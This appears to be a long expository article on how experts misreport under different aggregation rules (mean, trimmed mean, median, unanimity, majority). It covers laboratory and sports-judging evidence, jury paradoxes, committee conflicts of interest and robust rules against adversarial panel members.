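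With honest colleagues, the expert who prefers 65 needs to report only 85 to get the full effect. But if that expert and the one who prefers 85 both report 100, the panel drops only one of the two reports. Going back to an honest 65 would then lower the result from 33.3 to 21.7. Exaggerating therefore raises the result by 11.7 points among strategic colleagues, compared with 6.7 among honest ones. The spread of the others' reports limits how far one expert can move a trimmed mean, and strategic colleagues make that spread as wide as possible.

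When every expert is strategic, heavier trimming moves the result away from the middle of the scale and towards the median of the experts' preferred results, because the phantom votes move outwards. Honest panels don't show this pattern. For example, if five experts prefer results of 0, 0, 30, 36 and 100, honest reporting gives 33.2 under the mean, 22 under the trimmed mean and 30 under the median. Strategic reporting gives 36, 33.3 and 30. It raises the trimmed mean by more than 11 points, so exaggerations can't be relied on to cancel out.

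*Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (2023), the published version of the paper, adds that trimming a strategic panel's reports raises the average member's satisfaction but makes the least satisfied member worse off. In the first example, the average distance between the result and an expert's preferred value falls from 29 points under the mean to 27.7 under the trimmed mean and 26 under the median. For the expert who prefers 85, the distance rises from 45 to 51.7 and then 60.

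### Testing the theory on students

Louis and colleagues tested these predictions on 135 students at the University of Cyprus, with 45 students for each of the three rules in the table. In each round, the computer put the students into new groups of five and gave each student a different preferred number from 1 to 100. Each group voted to choose one number, and a student earned 100 points minus the distance between that number and their preferred one. Students could see all five preferred numbers and watch the others' votes. They could change their own vote for about 20 seconds, until voting closed at an unannounced moment. Most sessions ran for 80 rounds, but a technical fault ended one after 76.

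| Average distance, in points | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's result from the equilibrium result | 4.63 | 6.30 | 2.30 |
| Group's result from the honest result | 8.45 | 9.41 | 2.30 |
| Individual votes from preferred numbers | 20.28 | 19.53 | 12.54 |

Under both the mean and the trimmed mean, the equilibrium prediction fit the results better than the prediction that everyone votes honestly. A blend with 77% of the weight on equilibrium and 23% on honesty fit best. Most votes under these two rules were at one end of the scale. Dropping the highest and lowest votes did not significantly change how far the average student exaggerated.

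Students voted more honestly under the median than under the mean, but mainly those whose votes were likely to affect the result. Students with the middle number in their group voted an average of 2.8 points away from it. Those with the most extreme numbers voted an average of 18.6 points away from theirs, about as far as under the mean. Louis and colleagues suggest that these students voted almost at random because they had so little chance of changing the result.

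An experiment by Puppe and Rollmann also found a significantly higher share of honest votes under the median than under the mean, according to *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026). Renault and Trannoy cite an experiment on the mean by Marchese and Montefiori, in which people did not misreport strongly and the results fell between the predictions for honest and strategic reporting.

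The conditions of the Cyprus experiment favored equilibrium. The students knew exactly what everyone wanted and could adjust to one another's votes before the round closed, whereas a grant reviewer usually submits one score without seeing the others. The researchers also chose sets of numbers for which the three rules should give different results, so the gaps between the rules are larger than they would be for numbers picked at random. The experiment measured how far strategy moved the results, but it could not show whether strategy made a panel less accurate, because the task had no right answer.

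### When only some experts are strategic

Lior and Hurley (2002), in *Combining expert judgment*, compare different amounts of trimming on simulated panels where strategic voting occurs only with some probability. A panel can therefore contain any mixture of honest and strategic experts. This is closer to most real panels than having all honest or all strategic experts, and it removes the balance that kept the result near 39 in the opening example.

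Suppose each of those five experts is strategic with probability ½, independently of the others, and that strategic experts report the lowest or highest value on the scale. The expected mean is 39.5, halfway between the honest and strategic results. But the actual mean can range from 30, if only the three experts who want low results exaggerate, to 49, if only the other two do. The standard deviation of the mean is 4.8 points.

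Dropping one report at each end widens the range. The trimmed mean runs from 21.7 to 46.7 depending on which experts exaggerate, although it is 35 when everyone is honest and 33.3 when everyone is strategic. A panel whose results look sensible when everyone is strategic could therefore become less predictable if half its members became honest. Under the median, the expert who prefers 25 has no reason to exaggerate, and as long as that expert reports 25, the result stays at 25 no matter who else exaggerates.

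### Whether judges correct a biased colleague

In these models, experts exaggerate in opposite directions because they want different results. Sports judges tend to have an obvious bias towards athletes from their own country. In *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, Zitzewitz (2006) found that ski-jumping judges compensated for their colleagues' biases. As he explains in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (2014), a jumper with a compatriot on the panel received a higher score from that judge, but the other four marked the jumper down slightly, leaving no overall advantage.

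In figure skating, skaters with a compatriot on the panel also received higher marks from the other judges. Zitzewitz considers this evidence of vote trading, in which judges support one another's skaters, and he found that it accounted for most of the benefit of having a compatriot on the panel.

Vote trading is also easy to underestimate, because the usual test for bias compares the score from the performer's compatriot with the other judges' scores for the same performance. Suppose the compatriot on a panel of nine adds 5 points and the other eight judges add 2 each in return for favours. The compatriot's score looks only 3 points too high, but the mean has risen by 2.3 points, about four times what the compatriot's 5 points would have added alone.

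In 2002, figure skating ranked competitors by their median rank among the judges, so five of nine judges could decide the winner. At that year's Olympics, five judges allegedly agreed in advance to put a Russian pair first. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, notes that the median protects well against a minority of manipulators but may encourage manipulators to form a majority. After the scandal, the sport stopped revealing which judge gave which score, so that judges could more easily break such deals in secret. The total advantage of having a compatriot judge then rose by about 20%, although the increase was not statistically significant. At the 2026 Winter Olympics, 30 of 36 judges in the short programmes still scored their own country's skaters more favourably, according to an analysis by Lev Akabas of the sports business publication Sportico.

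Later research casts doubt on the ski-jumping result. *Nationalistic bias among international experts* (2022) found no significant change in the other judges' scores when a jumper had a compatriot on the panel. Amsterdam Business School's *Do preferences rather than performance decide who becomes an Olympic champion?* (2022) describes a study in which the other judges gave such jumpers higher style points, as in figure skating. Because the three ski-jumping studies each reached different results, a panel's designer shouldn't count on the other experts to cancel a known bias.

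Freeski halfpipe, in which skiers perform tricks in a large snow channel, offers a rare test of trimming. Until the 2018/19 season, the sport averaged the scores of five judges. It then switched to six judges, occasionally seven, and began dropping the highest and lowest scores. Krumer and colleagues compared 29,383 scores from before and after the change. Without trimming, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than the other judges gave for the same run. With trimming, the difference was 0.125 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

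The fall in measured bias between the two periods was not significant either, so the data are consistent with a real improvement but don't establish one. Krumer and colleagues calculate that enlarging the panel from five to six could by itself have reduced the measured bias by at most 20%, compared with the 66% they observed. But soon after the sport began trimming, it also introduced an automatic alert for unusual scores, which may have made judges more careful.

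Even without trimming, these judges exaggerated far less than the equilibrium models predict. Their scores for the same run differed by an average of only 2.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. A head judge watches for outliers, and the results sheet shows every judge's score, with the dropped ones now crossed out. A judge who reported 0 or 100 to help a compatriot would risk losing future appointments, and neither Renault and Trannoy nor Louis and colleagues include that risk in their models.

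## When the expert does not know what the others will report

Unlike the students in Cyprus, most experts have to report without knowing what the others will say. Whether this protects the panel depends on the rule and on whether the others' reports would change the expert's view of the right result.

### Guessing the others' reports under the mean

Suppose an expert on a panel of *n* wants a result of *p*, and the expert's loss is the square of the distance between the result and *p*. The others' reports add up to an unknown total, *T*. The expert's expected loss under the mean is then:

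((report + expected *T*)/*n* − *p*)² + (variance of *T*)/*n*²

The expert's report affects only the first term, which is zero when

best report = *n* × *p* − expected *T*

When a committee averages the reports of five experts, an expert who wants a result of 50 and expects the other four to average 40 does best by reporting 250 − 160 = 90. This holds whether the expert is sure of that average or thinks it equally likely to be 30 or 50. In the uncertain case, reporting 90 gives a result of 42 or 58, while an honest report of 50 gives 34 or 50. Reporting 90 halves the expected squared loss, from 128 to 64.

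Not knowing the other reports doesn't reduce the shift either. Reporting 90 instead of 50 raises the mean by 8 points whatever the others report. If they turn out to average 55, the expert has made a mistake and gets a mean of 62 instead of 54.

Only the ends of the scale limit how far the expert misreports. On a scale from 0 to 100, this expert reports 100 if the others' expected average is below 37.5 and 0 if it is above 62.5.

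If the loss is the distance itself instead of its square, the expert uses the median of the total *T* in the formula instead of its expected value. Suppose the others will average 20 with probability ⅓ and 50 with probability ⅔. Their expected average is still 40, but the median is 50, so this expert honestly reports 50. When the possible totals are spread symmetrically around their average, both kinds of expert send the same report.

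When everyone is strategic, experts still exaggerate even if they don't know what the others will report. Suppose five experts have preferred results drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 100, and each knows only their own. By symmetry, each expects the others' reports to average 50, so an expert who prefers *p* does best to report 5*p* − 200. Anyone who prefers less than 40 reports 0, and anyone who prefers more than 60 reports 100. On average, four of the five reports are either 0 or 100.

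Trimming can even let an expert exaggerate without risk. Suppose the panel drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, and the expert again wants 50. If the others report 30, 38, 42 and 50, the result is 43.3 whether the expert reports 50 or 90. If they report 10, 20, 50 and 80, an honest report of 50 gives 40, while a report of 90 gives 50. An expert who can't tell which of these two panels they are on loses nothing by reporting 90.

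### The median and the pass mark

Because the median is strategyproof, an expert with a fixed preferred result would send the same report even if the others' reports leaked.

Such a leak would help the expert under the mean. In the example where the others average either 30 or 50, an expert who knew which would report 100 if the average was 30 and 50 if it was 50, and their expected squared loss would fall from 64 to 18. But the average shift would also fall, from 8 points to 5, because the expert would no longer exaggerate unnecessarily. Keeping reports secret therefore makes a strategic expert less successful but doesn't necessarily reduce the shift.

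With a pass mark, the expected gain from misreporting depends on how likely the false score is to change the decision. Suppose a panel of five uses the mean, the pass mark is 60, and an expert whose honest score is 50 wants the proposal to pass. Reporting 100 instead changes the decision only if the other four scores average at least 50 but less than 62.5. If the expert thinks any average from 40 to 80 is equally likely, the chance of changing the decision is 12.5/40, or about 31%.

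A small chance of changing the decision doesn't deter an expert who wants the proposal to pass regardless of its merits, because without a penalty for lying, a false report can never make that expert worse off. A penalty may deter the expert if it is large enough relative to that chance. For example, if the expected penalty is a tenth of what a pass is worth to the expert, the expert gains from lying only when the chance of changing the decision exceeds 10%.

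### When a decisive vote is evidence

So far, the expert has wanted the same result whatever the evidence. An expert who wants the correct decision faces a problem that Austen-Smith and Banks (1996) raised about jurors in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. The expert's report matters only when it is pivotal, and being pivotal is evidence about what the others know, which can outweigh the expert's own evidence.

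In a simple example, five reviewers must decide whether to approve an item. Each looks for faults and is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Before the review, the item is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and all five reviewers consider approving a faulty item as bad as rejecting a sound one.

If approval must be unanimous, a reviewer's vote matters only when the other four approve. If those four are honest, none of them saw a fault. Each of their findings is four times as likely for a sound item as for a faulty one, so together they make the odds 4⁴, or 256 to 1, that the item is sound. A reviewer who did see a fault divides those odds by four, to 64 to 1, and should approve the item despite that finding unless approving a faulty item is at least 64 times as bad as rejecting a sound one.

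Under majority rule, a reviewer is pivotal when the others split two against two. Their findings cancel out, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of whatever the reviewer found, and an honest vote is best.

If only one reviewer reasons this way, the panel benefits. That reviewer always approves, which leaves the decision to the other four and raises the panel's accuracy under unanimity from 66.4% to 70.4%. If all five do it, the approvals mean less. In the symmetric equilibrium, a reviewer who saw no fault always approves, and one who saw a fault approves with some probability *s*. For the second reviewer to be willing to vote either way, the other four approvals must exactly offset the fault:

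((0.8 + 0.2*s*)/(0.2 + 0.8*s*))⁴ = 4

This gives *s* = 0.56. More than half of the reviewers who find a fault vote to approve.

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) applies this reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. It shows that unanimity may produce high rates of both wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal, and that larger juries may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. The same happens on the review panel, where approving a faulty item corresponds to convicting an innocent person.

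| Reviewers | Unanimity, honest: faulty approved | Unanimity, honest: sound rejected | Unanimity, strategic: faulty approved | Unanimity, strategic: sound rejected | Majority: either error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 48.8% | 7.9% | 37.0% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67.2% | 11.1% | 37.2% | 5.8% |
| 11 | Almost 0 | 91.4% | 13.7% | 37.2% | 1.2% |
| 21 | Almost 0 | 99.1% | 14.7% | 37.1% | 0.1% |

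If a five-member panel switches from majority rule to unanimity to keep faulty items out, and its reviewers are strategic, it lets through 11.1% of faulty items instead of 5.8%. Even with better coordination, unanimity would be less accurate than an honest majority vote. The most accurate plan under unanimity is for four reviewers to approve everything and leave the decision to the fifth, which gives an accuracy of 80%, compared with 94.2% for the honest majority vote.

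*Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a working paper, calls the result the "Jury Paradox" and notes that under unanimity the chance of a wrongful conviction never shrinks to zero, however large the jury. The result depends on the kind of evidence jurors have. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) replaces the two possible findings with a full range of stronger and weaker evidence, and identifies a condition under which unanimity is biased towards convicting the innocent.

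People do vote this way in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six under majority rule and unanimity. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well, but the groups' decisions departed from its predictions. The result for individual votes is therefore the safer guide to a real panel, where a unanimity rule gives well-meaning members a reason to hide their doubts.

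### Majority votes with lopsided evidence

Majority rule encouraged honesty in the example because the two kinds of error were equally likely. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2023) describes a vote on whether to adopt pandemic restrictions, which everyone wants only if the risk is high. A voter sees alarming evidence with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low.

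Suppose there are five voters and the two risk levels are equally likely beforehand. If the other four vote honestly, they split evenly with probability 0.0486 when the risk is high and 0.3456 when it is low. An even split therefore favours low risk by 7.1 to 1. The fifth voter's alarming evidence favours high risk by only 2.25 to 1, so they should still vote against the restrictions. Always voting against them raises the group's accuracy from 83.7% to 88.4%.

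Strategic voting can correct a bias in the evidence. If voters saw alarming evidence 80% of the time when the risk was high and 60% of the time when it was low, a large electorate voting honestly would adopt the restrictions by majority in both cases. Han and colleagues study equilibria in which no group of voters can gain appreciably by changing its votes together. In these equilibria, a large enough electorate almost certainly makes the decision that most voters would choose if they knew the true risk, as long as the voters whose minds are already made up can't settle the vote by themselves.

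A real panel may not find such an equilibrium. In another paper, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues show that many one-round majority votes have no equilibrium in which everyone follows the same strategy without randomising. The known equilibria require voters either to randomise or to take different roles, and five reviewers who never confer would struggle to coordinate on which of them should ignore their evidence. These equilibria are also usually hard to compute.

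Acharya and Meirowitz (2017), in *Sincere voting in large elections*, found that honest voting can also become an equilibrium again in large electorates when some voters have no evidence either way. If those voters are indifferent between the options, a tied vote must leave the odds even, so any voter with evidence has reason to follow it.

A tied vote can itself be evidence for one answer, which matters when choosing a rule. This happens if reviewers miss faults much more often than they raise false alarms, and honest majority voting may then not be an equilibrium.

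### Weaker members who suppress their own judgment

Equal votes give less competent members another reason to misreport. In *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007) start with a committee of two, in which one member is always right and the other sometimes errs. If one yes vote is enough to accept a proposal, the less competent member should always vote no, so that the decision depends only on the member who is always right.

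In the next example, a third member is always right and the other two are each right two-thirds of the time. If all three vote honestly, the majority is right with probability 8/9. If one of the weaker members switches to always voting yes, that probability falls to 5/6, so neither has a reason to change alone. But if one always votes yes and the other always votes no, their votes cancel out and the third member decides, so the committee is always right.

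The same arrangement would work on the earlier panel, which has one expert who is right 95% of the time and four who are right 70% of the time. If two of the four always vote yes and the other two always vote no, their votes cancel and the 95% expert decides alone. The panel's accuracy rises to 95%, from 90.3% when everyone votes honestly with equal weight. Optimal weights would give 95.4%.

This way of improving accuracy is dangerous because one expert now decides every case, even though the votes are formally equal. If that expert always votes wrongly, the panel is never right, whereas honest equal voting would still be right 65.2% of the time. The deference would also be hard to notice, because the votes of members who have given up their own judgment look like ordinary disagreement. An organisation could look for it by checking whether some members vote the same way regardless of the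 case.

When members share the same aim, the log-odds weights already give each opinion its proper influence, so an honest vote is always a best reply.

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich find that when votes must count equally, perhaps because they are secret, the best number of yes votes to require is the same whether the panel's members are honest, strategic or a mixture, provided they all want the right answer. A designer can therefore set the threshold without knowing which members vote strategically. The result may fail if members are surer of some opinions than others and can decide how confident they must be before voting yes.

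### When the right score depends on everyone's evidence

The same reasoning removes the median's guarantee. Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2023), in *Voting with interdependent values*, study experts whose preferred result is a weighted average of their own observation and the others':

preferred result = γ × own observation + (1 − γ) × average of the others' observations

When γ is 1, each expert cares only about their own observation, and their preferred result is fixed as before. When γ is 1/*n*, everyone wants the average of all the observations. Gershkov and colleagues give central bank boards as an example, because a shock in one region affects what other regions need. They cite a 2004 study of the US Federal Reserve's twelve-member interest-rate committee, which estimated the chairman's weight on his own view at between 0.15 and 0.20. Equal weighting would give each member's view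 0.083.

Suppose five experts all want the committee's decision to equal the average of their five observations, which are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. An expert who observes 90 expects the other four to average 50, and so estimates the overall average at 58. If the committee uses the median report, however, this expert's best report is neither 90 nor 58.

If the others report their observations, a report of *r* becomes the median only when two of theirs are below it and two are above. Those below average *r*/2 and those above average (100 + *r*)/2, so the four add up to an expected 100 + 2*r*. The expert should choose *r* to equal the preferred result in that case:

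*r* = (90 + 100 + 2*r*)/5, which gives *r* = 63.3

The expert's best report now depends on what the expert expects the others to observe and how they will report it. If the others adjust their reports in the same way, the best report changes again, to 74. Under a strategyproof rule, the expert would not need to predict what the others will report.

Under the mean, these experts can simply report what they saw, because the average of honest observations is exactly what each of them wants. In general, if the observations are independent and average 50, the formula for the best report under the mean becomes:

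best report = 50 + *n*γ × (own observation − 50)

With five experts, *n*γ is 1 (no exaggeration) when everyone wants the decision to match the overall average, and 5 when each wants it to match their own observation. The more the experts value one another's evidence, the less they exaggerate under the mean.

Gershkov and colleagues cite a result by Feng and colleagues for observations measured on a continuous scale. Without payments, a rule can give experts a reason to be honest whatever the others have seen only if its outcome does not depend on their reports.

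### Choosing between the mean and the median

Grüner and Kiel (2004), in *Collective Decisions with Interdependent Valuations*, compared the mean and the median in this setting. They showed that symmetric equilibria exist and examined how each rule performs as experts' preferred results depend more on one another's information.

In *Continuous decisions by a committee*, Rosar (2015) lets the designer choose which reports to allow as well as how to combine them, which changes the comparison between the mean and the median. If the designer chooses the allowed reports optimally and the experts' information is spread evenly over its range, the mean serves the group better than the median, for any number of experts and however much they care about one another's information. For a broader class of distributions, this result holds when the panel is large.

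The table shows the effect of the condition in the panel of five, where all the experts are strategic. It gives each rule's root-mean-square distance from the average of the five observations. The average observation is the best result for the group as a whole because it minimises the experts' combined squared losses.

| Rule | All want the overall average | Each wants their own observation |
|---|---|---|
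| Mean, reports from 0 to 100 | 0 | 10.3 |
| Mean, reports from 25 to 75 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Median | 6.2 | 9.8 |

With the full scale, the mean is better when the experts share an aim, and the median is slightly better when each cares only about their own observation. Narrowing the scale to between 25 and 75 almost halves the mean's error in the second case, because the experts have less room to exaggerate. It also cuts how far one expert can shift the mean from 20 points to 10. The median's error is at least 6.2 in both cases, whatever the scale, because its result depends on only one expert's observation.

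With the narrower scale, the panel can't report more than 75 even if all five experts observe 90. The narrower scale is also worse than the full scale when the experts share an aim, because it then suppresses honest reports. To choose the limits well, a designer needs records of how widely past observations varied and some idea of how much the experts' aims differ. If the designer lacks either, Rosar's result is a weak reason to give up the median.

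### How a conflict of interest makes reports coarse

Members of most real committees have partly shared and partly opposed aims. On a hiring committee, each member may favour candidates from their own field but still prefer a clearly better candidate from another. Li, Rosen and Suen showed in 2001 that even a mild conflict of this kind prevents members from fully revealing their evidence.

Suppose two reviewers each report the odds that their evidence gives in favour of a proposal. The panel multiplies the two reports and approves if the product is at least 1. One reviewer is lenient and would approve at combined odds of ½, while the other is strict and wants odds of 2. If the strict reviewer reports honestly, the lenient one should double their own odds. But if the strict reviewer expects this, they will divide their own odds by four, to cancel the doubling and apply their own standard.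 The lenient reviewer then has a reason to multiply by eight, and so on.

The process never settles at a point where each reviewer could work out the other's evidence from the other's report. If it did, the panel could build both reviewers' adjustments into its formula and ask for their unadjusted evidence. Honest reporting would then be an equilibrium under the new formula, which is impossible while the two reviewers want different standards.

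Coarser reporting is still possible. Each reviewer sends the highest allowed report if their evidence passes a personal threshold and the lowest if it doesn't, which amounts to a yes/no vote. Suppose two reviewers send reports from 0 to 1 and the panel approves when the sum reaches a set standard. One yes is enough under any standard above 0 and up to 1, while any standard above 1 and up to 2 requires a yes from both. Raising the standard from 0.2 to 0.9 therefore has no effect. Reports with several grades may also be possible, but the number of grades falls as the conflict grows.

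The conflict also changes the thresholds. Suppose each reviewer's evidence runs from 0 to 100. The likelihood of each value rises linearly from zero at 0 for sound proposals and falls linearly to zero at 100 for faulty ones. Sound and faulty proposals are equally common, and one yes vote is enough for approval. The strict reviewer considers approving a faulty proposal twice as bad as rejecting a sound one, and the lenient reviewer considers it half as bad. The table shows how strong the evidence must be for each reviewer to vote yes.

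| | Deciding alone | With a colleague who has the same standard | With each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer | 67 | 76 | 89 |
| Lenient reviewer | 33 | 56 | 38 |

The strict and the lenient reviewer are both more cautious on a panel than alone, because a yes vote matters only when the colleague votes no, and the colleague's no is evidence against the proposal. But when the two sit together, the strict reviewer raises their threshold to offset the colleague's leniency, and the lenient reviewer lowers theirs in response. The gap between their thresholds grows to 51 points, compared with 20 when each sits with a like-minded colleague. Votes on a mixed panel therefore make the members' standards look further apart than they are.

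The strict reviewer's expected loss would be 25% lower if they decided alone than if they stayed on the panel, but the lenient reviewer's would be 7% higher if they decided alone. Li, Rosen and Suen prove that when two such members have equally good evidence and gathering it costs them nothing, they can never both gain by letting one of them decide or by taking turns. A committee can still be worth keeping for the evidence it combines, even when its members' interests distort its decisions.

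They also find that members with stronger evidence cast the decisive vote more often, because their colleagues leave more decisions to them. Allowing abstention helps for a similar reason, since a member whose evidence turns out to be weak can leave the decision to a colleague without casting a misleading vote.

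## When the panel's designer does not know which experts are strategic

A designer usually has to choose the rule before knowing how accurate the members are or what they want. The designer can look for a rule that does reasonably well in every plausible case, or choose members to suit the rule. Both approaches rest on some assumption about the experts.

### Worst-case regret

The earlier panel has one expert who is right 95% of the time and four who are each right 70% of the time. The designer can't tell whether the 95% expert will vote honestly or always vote wrongly. A rule's regret in each case is how much less accurate it is than the best rule the designer could choose if they knew which case applied. Its worst-case regret is the larger of the two regrets.

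If the trusted expert is honest, the comparison rule uses the optimal weights and is right 95.4% of the time. If the expert is an adversary, the rule ignores that expert, follows the majority of the other four, breaks ties with a coin toss, and is right 78.4% of the time. It could do better by reversing the adversary's vote, but the usual benchmark uses only honest reports.

| Rule | Regret if the expert is honest (points) | Regret if always wrong (points) | Worst-case regret (points) |
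|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights for honest experts | 0 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| Equal weights | 5.1 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Ignore the trusted expert | 17.0 | 0 | 17.0 |

Equal weights have the lowest worst-case regret of the three. Unlike the 11% break-even calculation, this comparison doesn't require an estimate of how likely betrayal is. Randomizing the rule lowers worst-case regret further. If the panel uses equal weights but randomly goes against the trusted expert in 16% of even splits, its regret is 9.0 points in both cases.

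*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2025) explains why designers use regret instead of worst-case error. If the experts know nothing, every rule does badly, so the worst-case error can't distinguish a good rule from a poor one. Regret avoids this problem because it measures a rule's error relative to that of the comparison rule, which also does badly in that case.

### Dropping the k highest and k lowest votes

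Guo and Kong study a panel of *n* experts who answer a yes/no question. Up to *k* of them are adversaries, who know the right answer, see the other votes and can collude. The rest vote honestly and are all equally accurate, but the designer doesn't know whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

The panel gives a forecast from 0 (certainly no) to 1 (certainly yes), and its loss is the distance between the forecast and the truth. Guo and Kong prove that, if the share of adversaries is small enough, the lowest worst-case regret comes from counting yes as 1 and no as 0, dropping the *k* highest and *k* lowest votes and averaging the rest. With one possible adversary among ten experts, seven yes votes give a forecast of 6/8, or 0.75. The rule's worst-case regret is

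one honest expert's error rate × (1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ)

where γ is the share of adversaries. The table applies this to questions on which yes and no are equally likely and honest experts are equally accurate either way.

| Honest expert's accuracy | Largest share of adversaries for which the rule is optimal | Regret with no adversaries | With 10% | With 20% | With 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16.7% | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
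| 70% | 28.6% | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 37.5% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 44.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Beyond the limit in the second column, the designer does best to ignore the experts and always give the same answer, which has a regret of 0.50.

The proof uses a case in which no rule can reliably find the right answer from the votes. Suppose there are ten experts, one of them an adversary, and the nine honest experts are each right 80% of the time. When the answer is yes, either all nine honest experts say yes (77.5% of the time) or only one does (22.5%), and the adversary says no. When the answer is no, either none of the nine says yes (77.5%) or eight do (22.5%), and the adversary says yes. Whichever answer is correct, the total is always nine yes votes or one, and the majority is wrong 22.5% of the time. Someone who saw only the honest votes and knew this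 pattern would never be wrong, because nine or one yes votes would mean yes and eight or none would mean no.

This case arises only if the honest experts make their mistakes at the same time. The designer can't rule that out, so the regret depends on the share of adversaries, not on the size of the panel.

Protecting against shared mistakes raises the error rate when the mistakes are in fact independent. If the panel must give a decision instead of a forecast, the optimal rule drops *k* votes of each kind and follows one of the remaining votes at random. With eleven experts, one adversary and honest experts who are right 80% of the time, this rule errs about 22% of the time, regardless of how the honest experts' mistakes are correlated. A simple majority errs only 3.3% of the time if the mistakes are independent, but its worst-case regret is about 37 points. A designer with evidence that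 the experts err independently should prefer the majority vote.

Guo and Kong's experiment is consistent with this. They trained 100 image classifiers on different parts of one data set, used each to predict whether a picture belonged to a particular class, and added adversaries that always opposed the majority. Majority voting and the random rule with trimming were both correct about 96% of the time. Following a randomly chosen classifier without trimming was much less accurate, especially as the number of adversaries grew.

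The best rule also depends on how the designer measures loss. Squaring the distance punishes confident mistakes more heavily, so the best forecast is more cautious. For the panel of ten above, the forecast runs from 0.225 when at most one expert says yes to 0.775 when at least nine do, instead of from 0 to 1. To calculate this range, the designer must know how accurate the experts are and how often the answer is yes. Guo and Kong show that without either, the designer can do no better than answer ½ every time. Under the unsquared loss, the designer needs these figures only to check that the share of adversaries is below the limit.

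The designer must also guess *k*. With 20 experts, two adversaries and an honest error rate of 20%, the worst-case regret changes as follows.

| Votes dropped at each end | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 0.280 | 0.256 | 0.225 | 0.240 | 0.257 |

Here, dropping one vote too many does about half as much harm as dropping one too few. Guo and Kong's general formula for a wrong guess has a reversed sign. As printed, it implies that the plain mean is better than the rule they prove optimal, so the table uses a corrected calculation.

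The result fails if experts report probabilities and may differ in how much they know. Suppose one honest expert knows the answer, and the other honest experts know nothing and report 0.5. A single adversary can report the opposite answer with certainty, so the panel receives one 0, one 1 and 0.5 from everyone else. Whatever rule it uses, the panel cannot tell which extreme report is honest, so it learns nothing. With *m* possible answers, *m* − 1 adversaries can do the same, however many honest experts there are.

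This is consistent with the finding that trimming fails to stop exaggeration when every expert is strategic. Guo and Kong assume that most experts are honest and ask how much damage the rest can do. Trimming limits that damage, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to be honest. Their experts also vote only yes or no, so they can't exaggerate a moderate report.

### Experts who respond imperfectly

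An adversary who knows everything and never slips is an extreme assumption. Under quantal response, a model that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey applied to games in 1995, people choose better options more often but not always. If one option is worth *d* more than the other, the probability of choosing it is

1/(1 + e^(−λ*d*))

λ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When λ is 0 they choose at random, and as it grows their chance of choosing correctly approaches certainty.

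The formula implies that a strategic expert has less motive to lie when their vote is less likely to be pivotal. Suppose an expert gains 1 if the panel says yes, loses 1 if it says no, and has a λ of 2.5. On the earlier panel of five, where the expert is pivotal 26.5% of the time, a yes vote is worth 0.53 more than a no vote, and the expert votes yes 79% of the time. On a panel of 21, the expert is pivotal 3.1% of the time and votes yes only 54% of the time. This resembles the Cyprus experiment, in which students with little chance of changing the result seemed to vote almost at random.

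*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (Huang, Xia and Kong, 2026) applies the model to experts who all want the right answer but sometimes choose badly. The experts have the same λ, and each has independent evidence of the same quality, but the designer doesn't know how good that evidence is. The paper proves that a simple majority has the lowest possible worst-case regret if λ is below a threshold that depends on the size of the panel. With one or two experts, this holds for any finite λ.

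Noise helps the majority vote because no single vote can be conclusive when every expert sometimes makes mistakes. If experts never made mistakes, one yes vote might come from someone with conclusive proof and deserve to outweigh four no votes. The researchers' calculations show that a more complicated rule can beat the majority when there are five very reliable experts.

They also find that a group of imperfect experts can be more accurate than a group of perfect ones. Suppose a share price has a 25% chance of rising. If it is going to rise, every expert sees evidence that puts the chance of a rise at 40%. If it is going to fall, each expert is equally likely to see that same evidence or proof of the fall. Perfect experts always say "sell" because the chance of a rise never exceeds 40%. Consulting more of them therefore never raises the accuracy above 75%.

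Advisers with a λ of 2.5 say "buy" by mistake 27% of the time if the price will rise and 14% of the time if it will fall. With 100 of them, buying when at least 22 say "buy" would be right about 96% of the time, whereas a majority vote would almost always result in "sell". A designer therefore has to know the pattern of evidence to benefit fully from the noise, although Huang and colleagues show that a majority vote also benefits from it in some other cases.

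A test of the idea used GPT-4o mini, a small language model whose "temperature" setting controls how random its answers are. On 500 mathematics questions, single answers were slightly more accurate at temperature 0, but the most common of three or five answers was more accurate at higher temperatures.

The theorem doesn't cover experts with aims of their own, and Huang and colleagues also exclude shared errors and differences in reliability. The theorem gives a designer a reason to keep majority voting when experts are careless but well-meaning, but it doesn't show that majority voting protects against strategic ones.

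### Voting weights when preferences are unknown

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) considers a designer who doesn't know what members will want in future yes/no votes. It defines a member's responsiveness as the probability that the decision agrees with their vote. A rule is robust if, whatever the probabilities of different votes, at least one member's responsiveness is above one half.

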